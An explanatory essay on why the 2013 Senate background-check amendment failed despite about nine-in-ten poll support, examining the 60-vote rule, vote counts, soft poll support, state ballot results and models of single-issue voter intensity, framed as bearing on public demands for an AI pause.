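# Why background-check bills failed despite majority support, and what that suggests about demands for an AI pause

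## What did the Senate vote on in April 2013, and who stopped it?

A background check on a gun buyer is a search of government records, made before the sale, to see whether the law bars that person from having a gun. In 2013, US federal law required checks for sales by licensed dealers but not for sales between private individuals in the same state. On 17 April of that year, four months after a gunman killed twenty children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, the Senate voted on a proposal to require checks for some of those private sales. Polls put public support for wider checks at about nine in ten. The proposal failed because it got 54 of 100 votes and needed 60.

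The usual explanation for the failure of background-check bills is that a small group of voters who care a great deal about guns outweighed a much larger group who care only a little. This matters to people who want an AI pause (a halt or enforced slowdown in developing more capable AI systems), because many Americans tell pollsters they favour one but few rank it as a priority. But Senate rules, party loyalty and polls that overstated support may each have contributed to the 2013 result, so it helps to know what senators voted on and under what rules.

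### Which sales federal law already checked

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of selling guns to hold a federal licence. It also lists the people who may not have guns, among them people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanour. The Brady Act of 1993 added the background check. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control Legislation in the 113th Congress* describes how it works. A dealer looks at the buyer's identity document and then contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which the FBI began operating in November 1998. The answer is "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". If it is "delayed", the FBI has three business days to find out whether the buyer is on the prohibited list, and if the dealer has heard nothing by then, he may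 complete the sale. Between December 1998 and the end of 2010, federal and state officials ran more than 105.5 million of these checks and turned down nearly 1.8 million, or 1.7 percent.

None of this applied to sellers "not engaged in the business" of dealing in guns. Someone selling his own rifle to a stranger in the same state did not have to run a check or keep a record unless state law required it.

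The gap was narrower than the phrase "gun show loophole" implies. Licensed dealers had to run the same check for sales at a gun show or online as for sales in their shops. Private sellers committed a federal crime if they knowingly sold to a prohibited person, and they could not sell to anyone they had reason to believe lived in another state. But they did not have to find out whether a buyer fell into either group.

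Nobody knew how many guns changed hands without a background check. President Barack Obama, who made wider checks the centre of his gun policy, put the share of sales without a check at 40 percent. Moorhead (2013), in *Fact-checking reactions to gun proposal's failure* for PolitiFact, noted that the figure came from a 16-year-old study and that no newer evidence confirmed or corrected it, and rated the claim half true.

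### From Newtown to the Senate floor

On 14 December 2012 a 20-year-old man shot and killed twenty first-grade pupils and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown. He had already killed his mother, who, according to press accounts, legally owned the guns he used. Within a week Obama set up a task force under Vice President Joe Biden, and on 16 January 2013 the White House published a plan with 18 proposals for Congress. Three drew most of the attention: universal background checks (which would require a check for almost every gun sale, including private ones), a renewed ban on the military-style rifles that gun-control supporters call assault weapons, and heavier penalties for gun trafficking.

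In March, before any bill reached the full Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved universal checks and the assault weapons ban, each by a party-line vote of 10 to 8. Harry Reid of Nevada, the Democratic majority leader, then put together a bill, S. 649, that included the checks but not the ban. The Portland Press Herald reported that he thought the checks had a better chance without the ban.

Even so, S. 649 needed Republican votes, and its section on checks, written by the New York Democrat Charles Schumer, was too strict to attract them. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, set out to write a milder one. Both had strong gun-rights credentials, and Toomey had an "A" rating from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights organisation. They announced a deal on 10 April, and the next day Manchin offered it as amendment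 715, which would have replaced Schumer's section. Some liberals complained that it did too little. Schumer, who co-sponsored it, begged them not to reject a good measure because it was imperfect.

### What the Manchin-Toomey amendment would have done

The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record (2013), covered any private sale at a gun show, which it defined as an event with 75 or more firearms on offer. It also covered any private sale that came about through an advertisement or listing, on the internet or in a publication, whether the seller or the buyer had placed it. The seller would have had to take the gun to a licensed dealer, who would take possession of it and run the check as though selling from his own stock. Instead of undergoing a check, a buyer could have shown a state gun permit less than five years old, provided the state had checked his record before issuing it.

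Other private sales would have remained exempt. A man could still have sold a pistol to a colleague after a conversation at work without a check, and so could someone selling from a personal collection at home, as long as he had not advertised. Spouses, parents, children, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews and first cousins could have sold to one another without a check even at a gun show. The U.S. Senate's *Public Safety and Second Amendment Rights Protection Act of 2013* (2013), the full draft of the amendment, also exempted temporary loans for hunting and sport. The measure therefore fell well short of universal background checks, although both supporters and opponents often talked about it as if it required them.

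The sponsors included several clauses against a gun registry, a central government list of who owns which guns. One reaffirmed the existing ban on a federal registry. Another instructed courts not to read anything in the measure as allowing one, "directly or indirectly". A third forbade the Attorney General to consolidate or centralise records of gun sales or ownership. Breaking that rule would have carried up to 15 years in prison, compared with up to five for selling a gun to a prohibited person without the new check.

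The amendment also included several provisions that gun owners wanted. Dealers could have sold handguns to residents of other states, which federal law did not allow. Travellers carrying an unloaded, locked-away gun would have had more protection from arrest under local law. Veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs judged mentally incompetent could have appealed before losing their right to buy a gun. Checks at gun shows would have had to finish within 48 hours, later 24, instead of three business days. But states that failed to send their records to the federal system would have lost between 10 and 15 percent of a federal crime-fighting grant, according to the summary from the Office of Senator Joe Manchin, *The Public Safety and Second Amendment Rights Protection Act*.

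Alan Gottlieb of the Second Amendment Foundation, a veteran gun-rights campaigner, thought his side had gained more from the deal. WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate* reports that he told an audience in Oregon he had helped write the measure, and said that "we just hung a million ornaments on it" and "I think we snookered the other side." But Robert Spitzer, a political scientist at the State University of New York, said that many of the pro-gun clauses only repeated existing law and that the gains for gun owners were marginal. Gottlieb withdrew his support on the day of the vote.

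### What opponents said, and how it compares with the text

Opponents' most common objection concerned a gun registry. Senator Mike Johanns of Nebraska said the amendment "would be a first step on the path to a national gun registry", according to The Washington Times (2013). Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, called it a "slippery slope of compromising the Second Amendment", a remark that Brookings, the Washington think tank, quoted the next day in a commentary hostile to him. Obama answered that the amendment outlawed any registry, and PolitiFact rated him correct. This refutes the claim that the amendment would have created a registry, but it is a weaker answer to Grassley, who was predicting what later laws would do. Congress could repeal the ban, so it would not much reassure someone who expected that to happen.

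CBS News' *Background checks voted down; Senate gun bill in peril* (2013) quotes a statement by Chris Cox, the NRA's chief lobbyist, that the amendment would have required "lifelong friends, neighbors and some family members" to get federal permission for a sale or face prosecution. PolitiFact rated this mostly false. Friends and neighbours would have needed a check only if they met at a gun show or one of them had advertised. The part about "some family members" was slightly true, since the list of exempt relatives stopped at first cousins, but a second cousin would have needed a check only in those same two cases.

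Opponents also said that the amendment would not work. Cox argued that wider checks "will not reduce violent crime or keep our kids safe in their schools", and several Republicans said that none of the proposals would have prevented Newtown. They were right on that narrower point, and Dianne Feinstein of California, one of the Senate's strongest supporters of gun control and the sponsor of the assault weapons ban, agreed with them. She told the Senate that background checks "would not have prevented Newtown" because the killer's mother had bought the guns legally (Congressional Record, *Safe Communities, Safe Schools Act of 2013*, 2013). She still backed the checks because she thought they would stop other killers.

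The NRA made the broader claim that checks at gun shows do nothing about crime, but after the Columbine school shooting in 1999 it had run newspaper advertisements that called instant checks at gun shows "reasonable". It has acknowledged changing its mind.

### The sixty-vote rule

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate in a final vote. But Senate rules set no general limit on debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, a step known as cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore keep a bill from reaching a final vote by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. Today they don't have to speak for hours, because it is usually enough for everyone to know that 41 senators won't vote to end debate.

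The background-check amendment failed without a filibuster, under a 60-vote threshold that its supporters had accepted. On 16 April the leaders of the two parties agreed that each amendment to S. 649 would need 60 votes to pass. The Senate makes such agreements by unanimous consent, so any senator could have blocked this one by objecting, but none did. Supporters probably accepted the threshold because opponents could have filibustered the amendment anyway, and the agreement at least guaranteed a recorded vote.

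The bar also protected them from something. The Congressional Research Service lists the results for all nine amendments:

| Sponsor | What the amendment would have done | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchin and Toomey | Checks on private sales at gun shows and through advertisements | 54–46 | Failed |
| Grassley | Republican substitute: trafficking offences and changes to the existing check system | 52–48 | Failed |
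| Leahy | New offences for gun trafficking and for buying a gun on someone else's behalf | 58–42 | Failed |
| Cornyn | Make states honour each other's permits to carry a concealed gun | 57–43 | Failed |
| Feinstein | Ban on assault weapons | 40–60 | Failed |
| Burr | Require a judge's finding before a veteran judged incompetent loses gun rights | 56–44 | Failed |
| Blumenthal | Ban on magazines of more than ten rounds | 46–54 | Failed |
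| Barrasso | Cut police grants to governments that release information on gun owners | 67–30 | Passed |
| Harkin | Expand mental health grants | 95–2 | Passed |

Five of the seven defeated amendments had majority support. John Cornyn's amendment on concealed guns, a long-standing goal of the gun-rights side, got three more votes than background checks did. Under simple majority rule, the Senate would have added both to the bill, and gun-control supporters might not have wanted the result. The 60-vote rule explains why 54 votes were not enough for background checks, but it did not help only the NRA that afternoon.

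### Who voted which way

Four Republicans voted for the Manchin-Toomey amendment: Susan Collins of Maine, Mark Kirk of Illinois, John McCain of Arizona and Toomey himself. Four Democrats opposed it: Max Baucus of Montana, Mark Begich of Alaska, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Mark Pryor of Arkansas. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported the amendment but also voted no, because only a senator on the winning side may ask for a vote to be held again. Majority leaders routinely do this when they see that they are about to lose. Counting Reid as a supporter, the Senate favoured the amendment by 55 to 45, with 51 Democrats (including the independents who sat with them) and four Republicans in favour, and 41 Republicans and four Democrats against.

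Much of the anger afterwards fell on the four Democrats, but they were not fully to blame. If they and Reid had all voted yes, the amendment would still have failed with 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needed. Supporters needed at least one more Republican, and the 41 Republicans who voted no were just enough to block it.

The four Democrats partly fit the story of senators who feared gun voters. All four represented states that leaned Republican, and three of them faced re-election in 2014. But Heitkamp had until 2018, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat from Louisiana, which was just as unfriendly to Democrats, voted yes. Of the four Republicans who voted yes, only Collins faced re-election in 2014, and she, Kirk and Toomey all represented states that leaned Democratic. State politics therefore influenced senators in both parties as expected, but it didn't decide every vote.

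The Senate never took a final vote on S. 649. The House, where Republicans had the majority, never brought a comparable bill to the floor, and later bills for universal checks failed too.

### Obama's question, and three terms for answering it

About ninety minutes after the vote, Obama spoke in the White House Rose Garden with parents from Newtown beside him. In the remarks, posted as *President Obama Speaks on Common-Sense Measures to Reduce Gun Violence* (The White House, 2013), he said Americans were trying to figure out how something could have 90 percent support and still not happen. The NRA's lobbying arm disputed that figure in *Another "90 Percent" Lie* (NRA-ILA, 2013). Obama said the gun lobby had lied about the bill, that the lies had upset "an intense minority of gun owners", and that this had "intimidated a lot of senators". Ross Baker, a political scientist at Rutgers University,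 also pointed to intensity, but without accusing anyone of lying. He told the Portland Press Herald that the vote was a "textbook example of intensity trumping preference".

Intensity here means how much a voter cares about an issue, as shown by whether it changes their vote or leads them to act, such as by writing to a senator or giving money. This differs from how firmly they answer a pollster. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll from that spring, nearly everyone who favoured wider checks said they favoured them "strongly", but saying so required no further action. A voter who strongly favours background checks but, because of taxes, abortion or party, still votes for a senator who blocked them has shown low intensity on guns.

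Salience is how high an issue ranks, at a given moment, among the things the public thinks important. It can rise after a massacre and fall again within months. Two days after the vote, the NRA's lobbying arm made use of this by citing an April Gallup poll in which only 4 percent of Americans named guns as the country's biggest problem (NRA-ILA, 2013). An issue can have low salience nationally and still matter enormously to a few people.

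Those few include single-issue voters, who will vote for or against a candidate on one issue alone. Under the intensity explanation, politicians fear these voters because no amount of agreement on other subjects will win them back.

It is less certain than Obama and Baker suggested that the gun-rights side had enough single-issue voters in 2013. The same Post-ABC poll asked people whether they could support a politician who disagreed with them on gun control but agreed with them on other issues. In households with guns, 60 percent said yes, and the share in households without guns was almost identical. If gun owners in general were far more likely than everyone else to vote on guns alone, the two groups' answers should have differed more. The theory could still be right. Most people in gun-owning households supported the checks, so the committed opponents may be too small a group to noticeably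 change the average, and answers about a hypothetical candidate are weak evidence of how people vote.

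## Do nine in ten Americans really support background checks?

The intensity explanation is meant to account for why a majority of nine in ten lost. If the real majority in 2013 was smaller, or collapsed once somebody argued against the bill, there is less to explain. Support for the idea of wider checks was very high in 2013 and still is. Support for the actual bill was lower, and it was lower still when voters in four states voted on wider checks directly.

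### What people told pollsters

Days before the Senate vote, 86 percent of Americans supported a law requiring "background checks on people buying guns at gun shows or online" in the ABC News/Washington Post poll *Support for Gun Checks Stays High* (2013). Seventy-six percent supported it strongly, and 9 percent strongly opposed it. The pollsters had asked almost the same question five times since 1999 and found at least 88 percent in favour each time. Gun owners supported the law as much as everyone else did.

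*Gun Rights Proponents More Likely to Vote on Issue* (Pew Research Center, 2013) put support slightly lower, with 81 percent in early May favouring checks on private sales and sales at gun shows. Support hardly differed between Democrats (83 percent), Republicans (81) and independents (80). Pew and the three other polling operations it compared itself with all found support above 80 percent, although some had recorded a drop since January.

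So Obama's 90 percent was slightly too high by April. David Moore, a former Gallup editor who often criticises polls for producing opinions that people don't hold, looked at the figures that month and answered "Pretty Much!" to the question in his title, *Do 9 of 10 Americans Really Support Gun Buyer Background Checks?* (Moore, 2013).

Newer polls show similar support. *Background Checks and Waiting Periods*, from Stanford Public Pulse, reviewed 14 questions from nine national surveys conducted between June 2022 and November 2023. Most found support between the high 70s and 92 percent. Quinnipiac University asked an identical question in 2022 and 2023 and got 92 percent both times. The lowest figure, 74 percent, came from a question about whether the president should impose checks by executive order, and some people may have disliked the use of an executive order for reasons unrelated to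 guns. The review found no survey questions on the subject from 2024 to 2026, so the newest evidence is about three years old.

They concluded that support shows "very little sensitivity to question wording". This is good evidence that the nine-in-ten figure doesn't come from a trick question. But all of these questions describe the policy in a line or so, and respondents usually don't hear who opposes it, what it would require of a private seller, or which loans between friends it would make a crime. Stanford Public Pulse also complained that gun polls rarely measure how strongly people feel or how guns rank against other issues. Its advice that politicians run "little political risk" by backing checks therefore goes further than its data, because it assumes the support would survive a political fight.

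### Support for the bill was lower

Gallup's polling in the week after the Senate vote gives a rough idea of how much the description of a measure affects support for it. Over four days in April, 83 percent of Americans said they would vote for a law requiring checks on all gun purchases. Over the same four days, Gallup reminded people that the Senate had just voted down a measure to expand checks and asked whether it should have passed; 65 percent said yes and 29 percent said no (*Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate*, 2013). Support for the Senate measure was 18 points lower, even though it was milder.

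Pew found a smaller drop, from 81 percent for the idea to 73 percent who wanted Congress to pass the bill if it came back. The drop was by far the largest among Republicans:

| Group | Favour the checks | Want the bill to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83% | 88% |
| Independents | 80% | 71% |
| Republicans | 81% | 57% |
| Republican and Republican-leaning gun owners | 79% | 43% |
| Republicans and Republican leaners who agreed with the Tea Party | 63% | 28% |

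(The Tea Party was a movement of conservative activists that had helped to defeat several moderate Republicans in primary elections since 2010.)

Pew asked the people who liked the checks but not the bill, about a tenth of the public, why they opposed it. A fifth of them thought the bill was flawed or contained more than background checks. Others worried about individual rights or about giving the government more power, and some thought criminals would get guns anyway. These are real reasons, and they are consistent with supporting background checks. But they echo what opponents had been saying for weeks, and Democrats moved slightly the other way, which is hard to explain by the text of the bill. Many people in both parties were probably reacting to who supported the bill and who opposed it.

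Support fell furthest when the question mentioned gun control. Interviewers for Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013), a survey with The Washington Post, told people that the Senate had voted down "new gun control legislation, including background checks on gun purchases", and asked how they felt. Forty-seven percent were disappointed or angry and 39 percent were relieved or very happy, with more very happy (20 percent) than angry (15 percent). Among those who had followed the debate closely, The Washington Times reported, the split was 48 percent to 47.

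Gallup's 65 percent is a better estimate of support for the checks than that 47 percent. The question behind the 47 percent bundled the checks with the rest of the gun legislation, and some people who liked the bill may not have cared much that it failed. iMediaEthics' *4 Ways Slate Misinterpreted the Failed Gun Control Vote Poll* objected to Slate's drawing large conclusions from the same numbers. YouGov's *Gun Control's Failure In The Senate* (2013) found support close to Gallup's figure, with 71 percent for universal checks and 15 percent against.

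### Four states vote

In some American states, citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. Gun-control groups did this in Washington in 2014 and in California, Nevada and Maine in 2016. The Washington, Nevada and Maine measures required a background check for most private gun sales. California's Proposition 63 required a check to buy ammunition and banned possessing magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

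A model by the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and Devin Caughey uses national surveys to estimate how many people in each state support a policy. The table compares the model's estimates, as listed in *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore, 2022), with the actual vote.

| Measure | Expected yes | Actual yes | Shortfall | Raised by supporters (two closest contests) |
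|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% | 22 points | – |
| California, 2016 (ammunition) | 91% | 63% | 28 points | – |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% | 36 points | More than $15 million |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% | 35 points | $7.3 million |

Nevada's measure passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. Maine's lost, with 48.2 percent in favour.

The Maine measure failed even though its supporters raised $7.3 million and its opponents $1.3 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American elections. Most of the supporters' money came from Everytown for Gun Safety, a group financed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Nearly all of the opponents' money came from the NRA.

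Support for background checks fell in Maine's polls. In March 2013, 89.6 percent of residents told a local pollster that they favoured mandatory checks on all potential gun buyers. Three years later, when there was a specific proposal, 66 percent supported it. Support fell to 61 percent in September 2016 and 52 percent in late October, and was lower again in the vote two weeks later. Gallup had reasoned in 2013 that national support was so high that there were probably majorities for background checks in every state, which was probably right about what people in Maine would tell a pollster.

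Some of what changed people's minds was true. Maine's proposal, Question 3, covered transfers as well as sales, and defined "transfer" to include lending a gun. It exempted loans to family members, loans while the borrower was hunting, and loans in the owner's presence. Gun Owners of Maine, a gun-rights group, told voters that a man who lent his neighbour a rifle at home for a hunt the next morning would commit a crime. This seems correct, because the loan would begin before the hunt did. The group also said that returning the rifle would be a second crime, "this time a felony". That was an exaggeration, because the heavier penalty applied only to a second conviction.

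Mark Brewer, a political scientist at the University of Maine, told The Christian Science Monitor that a measure covering only sales would have had a better chance in Maine (*Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?*). He also thought voters resented a campaign run by "meddlesome big-city outsiders". If he is right about sales, the Maine vote is an imperfect guide to the narrower Manchin-Toomey amendment, which exempted temporary loans for hunting and sport.

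### Would a national referendum have lost?

Nate Cohn, who covers polling for the New York Times, brought the four results together in June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Advocates were again asking why Congress would not pass something nearly everyone wanted. Cohn suggested that "their problem could also be the voters, not just politicians or special interests."

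He noted that polls implied more than 80 percent of voters in these states would say yes, but between 48 and 63 percent did. He also found that the results nearly matched those of the 2016 presidential election, down to individual counties. A policy that had support from both parties in polls had divided voters much as Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump did. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers guns, drew the same conclusion from his figures.

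Maine's counties fit this well. Only three of the sixteen, Cumberland, Knox and York, gave Question 3 a majority, and Clinton won all three. Every county Trump carried voted no, and in Piscataquis, his best county, only 27 percent voted yes.

If background checks perform about as well as a Democratic presidential candidate, a national referendum in 2016 would have been close and might well have lost. Maine and Nevada are the most useful states to look at because they voted much like the country. Clinton won each by two to three points and the national popular vote by about two. Background checks lost in Maine and barely passed in Nevada, after supporters had raised more than $22 million in the two states.

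Moore disputed Cohn's claim that Clinton did better than the background-check measures in the same states. Moore compared her percentage of the vote with the percentage voting yes and found that the measures did slightly better in California, Nevada and Maine, and 17 points better in Washington.

Cohn has the better case on this point. Clinton won Maine with a little under 48 percent because several candidates were running, but a ballot question has only two answers, so 48 percent loses. Comparing margins is fairer. Clinton beat Trump by about 3 points in Maine, where the measure lost by almost 4. She won Nevada by more than 2 points, and the measure won by less than 1. She won California by 30, and the measure won by about 26. For Washington, Moore used a 2016 measure that was not about background checks. The state's background-check measure had passed two years earlier with 59 percent,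 almost exactly Clinton's share of the two-party vote there.

### Why ballots and polls disagree

The better replies to Cohn accept his numbers but dispute what they measure. Mellman (2022) was the pollster for the yes side in Nevada, so he had a reason to defend the polls but also saw the campaign from the inside. In *Polls vs. initiative results*, he first points out that three of the four measures passed, which Cohn does not mention in the text of his article.

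Mellman attributes part of the shortfall to the ballot's wording. A pollster might ask whether you support background checks on all gun buyers. Nevada's ballot asked whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" to prohibit certain transfers "except in certain circumstances". Before the campaign, his firm tested several lawyer-drafted descriptions of the same measure, and support varied by 25 points across them.

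Mellman's result is compatible with the Stanford finding that wording hardly matters, because Stanford compared only plain descriptions, while Mellman compared legal drafts, some of which made people wonder what they were agreeing to. His explanation works less well for Maine, where Question 3 lost even though it began "Do you want to require background checks", about as plainly as a pollster would put it.

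His other explanations fit Maine better. Opponents of a ballot measure look for a flaw in it, and sometimes make one up. In Nevada they said that lending your niece a gun while you were hunting together would make you a criminal. The measure exempted such loans, and police officers said so in advertisements, but the attack still changed votes. Mellman had also warned his clients that more than half of Nevada's voters were gun owners, Republicans or both, and that the measure would be in trouble if people voted according to which side they were on. Republican leaders and gun groups worked to get them to vote that way.

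Cohn gave another reason. People who are unsure tend to vote no, since that keeps the law as it is. In a survey, where a yes doesn't change the law or create a new crime, they tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes.

These effects also appear on other issues. According to Mellman, polls put support for labelling genetically modified food at 89 to 95 percent, but voters in Washington state rejected it. Cohn wrote that guns were different from other issues, but also that voter identification rules and parental notification for abortion, which conservatives favour, had fallen short of their polling at the ballot box by nearly as much. Moore noticed the inconsistency. If most policies with 85 percent support in the polls lose 20 to 30 points in a campaign, the gun results are mostly evidence about how well such polls predict votes, rather than about guns.

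Mellman concludes that ballot results are often a poor measure of what people want, and Moore concludes that polls and ballots measure opinion in different ways. They may both be right, but a senator deciding how to vote on a background-check bill needs to know what people will think after the NRA and his next opponent have spent months describing the bill to them. The votes in Maine and Nevada are the best available evidence of that. By 2022 Moore had become more doubtful about the polls. He called the 81 to 91 percent that the model predicted "implausibly high" and blamed pollsters for counting people with no real opinion alongside people who had one.

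### People who think checks are already the law

Some of the support may come from people who don't know they are asking for a change. In January 2016 researchers at Yale found that 77 percent of Americans favoured universal background checks, while 53 percent favoured stricter gun laws. Universal checks would be a stricter law, so anyone who favours them should also favour stricter laws. The researchers thought the gap arose because 41 percent of respondents mistakenly believed that federal law already required a check for every gun purchase.

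It is easy to believe mistakenly that universal checks already exist, because anyone who has bought a gun from a shop has gone through a check, and most people have never bought one privately. But someone who says he supports universal checks because he thinks they exist is approving of the status quo, and has no reason to be angry with a senator who votes against them.

Telling supporters of universal checks that the law does not require such checks may not win them over to stricter gun laws in general. In the same survey, supporters who already knew this were more likely to favour stricter laws, but people who know the details of gun law probably differ in other ways from people who don't. The campaign in Maine spent months telling voters that private sales went unchecked, and support fell.

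### What a vote on guns alone can measure

A ballot measure on guns lets people vote on that issue alone, which neither a poll nor an ordinary election does. Markarian and Newman (2024), in *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy*, used such measures to study whether living near a mass shooting changes how people vote.

On 23 September 2016 a man shot and killed five people at the Cascade Mall in Burlington, Washington. Less than seven weeks later the state voted on a red-flag law, which allows a court to take guns away from someone it finds dangerous. Washington had also voted on background checks in 2014, which gave Markarian and Newman a measure of each precinct's support for gun control before the shooting. They compared precincts near the mall with those further away, holding constant the 2014 vote, the 2012 vote for Obama, income, education and several other factors.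 Support for the red-flag law was about 3 points higher within five miles of the mall, and the effect had nearly vanished 20 miles away. Three other shootings in Washington and California produced smaller effects in the same direction.

But precincts near the mall were no more likely than others to vote for Clinton once the same factors were held constant. Earlier studies had looked only at votes for Democratic candidates, and some had concluded that mass shootings have no electoral effect. Markarian and Newman think candidate votes were the wrong measure, because a vote for a candidate is a "bundle of sticks" in which guns are only one issue.

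This helps to separate soft opinions from low-intensity ones, which a poll combines. A person in Maine who told a pollster that he favoured checks and then voted no on Question 3 had a soft opinion. A person near the Cascade Mall who voted for the red-flag law because of the shooting, but didn't change their choice for president, had a firm enough opinion but low intensity. The intensity explanation depends on there being people of the second sort, and the study suggests that they exist. The evidence is limited, though, because the five-mile zone contained only 53 precincts and about 22,000 voters, and all four shootings took place on the West Coast.

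The study also bears on the argument between Cohn and Mellman. The 2014 vote on background checks by itself explained 85.5 percent of the variation between precincts in the 2016 vote on the red-flag law. The two measures had different wording and separate campaigns, so their results should match less closely if legal language and misleading advertisements mainly decided such votes. Voters either had settled views on gun control or were voting with their party, and both explanations make it less likely that a better-drafted question would recover the missing 30 points.

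Washington's red-flag law got 69 percent of the vote, ten points more than background checks had, although polls usually find background checks more popular. In Maine, about 63 percent of voters approved a red-flag law in November 2025, nine years after rejecting background checks in Question 3. A gunman had killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023, which may explain much of the difference. But Maine's voters apparently also objected to a gun law that would apply to them. Question 3 would have required ordinary gun owners to go to a dealer before selling a rifle to a friend, whereas a red-flag law requires nothing of them.

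### How much of the puzzle is left

In April 2013, 86 percent of the public supported wider checks and 55 senators, counting Reid, supported the amendment, a gap of 31 points. Gallup found 65 percent support for the measure itself, which reduces the gap to 10 points. The ballot results reduce it further. Subtracting 30 points, roughly the average shortfall in the four states, from the national figure leaves support at about 56 percent, and Cohn's comparison with Clinton puts it closer to half. These estimates are rough because advocates picked the four states, which are not a sample of the country, and because the Senate represents states rather than people. But soft support probably accounts for at least two-thirds of the gap between the public and the Senate, and could account for all of it.

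That would make the 2013 result much less strange. A public that split 55 to 45 after a hard campaign would be similar to a Senate that split 55 to 45, and a bill with that much support fails when it needs 60 votes.

Soft support in the polls does not explain why 41 of the 45 Republican senators voted against the bill. Fifty-seven percent of Republican voters wanted Congress to pass it, according to Pew's survey, which was taken after the Senate debate and weeks of argument about registries. The senators' votes matched the views of Republicans who owned guns or sympathised with the Tea Party. Most Republicans in those two groups did not want the bill, and their views counted for more than those of the rest of the party.

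## How can a small group of voters outweigh a large majority?

A senator who cared only about reelection could have had a good reason to vote against the 2013 bill even if most of their voters wanted it. This is partly because each voter has only one vote for senator, and has to use it to judge everything the senator does on taxes, health care, abortion, guns and other issues.

### One vote for many issues

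A voter who favours background checks but agrees with a senator on taxes can't vote against her on one issue and for her on the other. This can defeat a majority even if all voters care about the issues equally. Suppose five voters choose between two candidates, X and Y, who disagree on three issues. Two of the voters agree with X about everything. Each of the other three agrees with X on a different issue and with Y on the remaining two. X has the more popular position on every issue, by three to two, but Y wins the election by three to two.

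This is called the Ostrogorski paradox. Drutman argues in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* that something like it happens in American elections. In the data he describes, majorities prefer the Democrats' position on each individual issue, but Democrats have a majority in only 54 percent of the possible bundles of issues. He thinks Republicans also benefit from the intensity of their support.

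Bundling matters most for secondary issues, which most voters have an opinion on but don't use to choose candidates. Guns fit this description, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans named gun control as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2017 surveys. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that voters have little hold over politicians on such issues. John List and Daniel Sturm, also economists, pointed out that single-issue voters are an exception. They will vote a politician out over a secondary issue, so she has to worry about them even if she can ignore everyone else on that issue. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) models this for the US Senate.

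### Size times intensity

In the model, a politician votes yes or no on one gun law in each of the two periods of her term, then faces an election. Voters fall into three groups: a minority that wants the law, a minority that opposes it, and a majority that doesn't much care. Each group has a size, n (its share of the electorate), and an intensity, α (how much its members care about guns compared with a main issue such as the economy). When she votes against a group's wishes, each member's opinion of her falls by α.

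Voters also like or dislike her for other reasons, and her general popularity rises and falls unpredictably. A voter re-elects her if all of this together meets some minimum standard, so a gun owner whom she has angered may still vote for her. But the larger α is, the more members of his group will decide she falls short and vote for someone else. The number of votes she can win or lose in each group is therefore proportional to n × α, and if she wants only to win, she sides with the minority for which that product is larger.

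Bouton and colleagues set the majority's intensity, α, to zero as a simplification, because they think it is orders of magnitude smaller than the minorities'. The size of the majority then has no effect in their model. This is a strong assumption, because a tiny intensity multiplied by a huge group can still come to a lot of votes. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

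| Group (invented figures) | Voters | Share who would switch their vote over the bill | Votes at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the bill | 850,000 | 1% | 8,500 |
| Oppose the bill | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |
| No opinion | 50,000 | 0% | 0 |

The senator loses 15,000 votes if she votes yes and 8,500 if she votes no. She therefore loses 6,500 more votes by voting yes, although 85 percent of voters want her to do it. If the people who desert her vote for her opponent instead of staying at home, voting yes leaves her 13,000 votes worse off against her opponent than voting no, a difference of 1.3 percent of the electorate, which is enough to decide a close race.

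The minority's advantage is quite fragile. Eight more committed supporters in every thousand would raise the share of the majority willing to switch from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent, or roughly 15,000 of its 850,000 members, which is enough to break even.

If a campaign can erode support for a bill, a larger share of the remaining supporters must be willing to switch votes over it to match the opponents who would. For example, if a hard campaign cut the bill's supporters from 850,000 to 560,000, about 2.7 percent of the remaining supporters would have to be willing to switch, even if none of the people who changed their minds cared enough to switch votes.

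Politicians might also side with a minority because it gives them money. Bouton and colleagues think this matters less, because lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2 percent of the amount spent on finance and insurance or on health. This is fair evidence that money isn't the main explanation, but a relatively small sum could still matter to a particular senator.

### Why the effect should be strongest near elections

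So far, everyone in the example knows how the senator voted. But in the model, voters are more likely to know about a recent vote than an old one. Bouton and colleagues call this a recency bias and cite experiments and election studies that find it. The penalty for angering a minority therefore grows as the election approaches.

The politician also has views of her own, or a party that wants her to vote a certain way. Suppose the senator in the example favours the bill enough to give up 4,000 votes for it. Suppose also that 40 percent of voters would know on election day about a vote she cast early in her term, and 80 percent would know about one from election year. Early in her term, voting yes would lose her 40 percent of 6,500 votes, or 2,600, so she votes yes. In election year it would lose her 5,200, so she votes no. Bouton and colleagues call this flip-flopping.

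She changes her vote during her term only if the gun minority is moderately strong. If opponents could move 30,000 votes instead of 15,000, she would lose 8,600 votes by voting yes even early in the term, so she would vote no throughout. If they could move only 10,000, she would never lose more than 1,200 by voting yes, and she would always vote her conscience.

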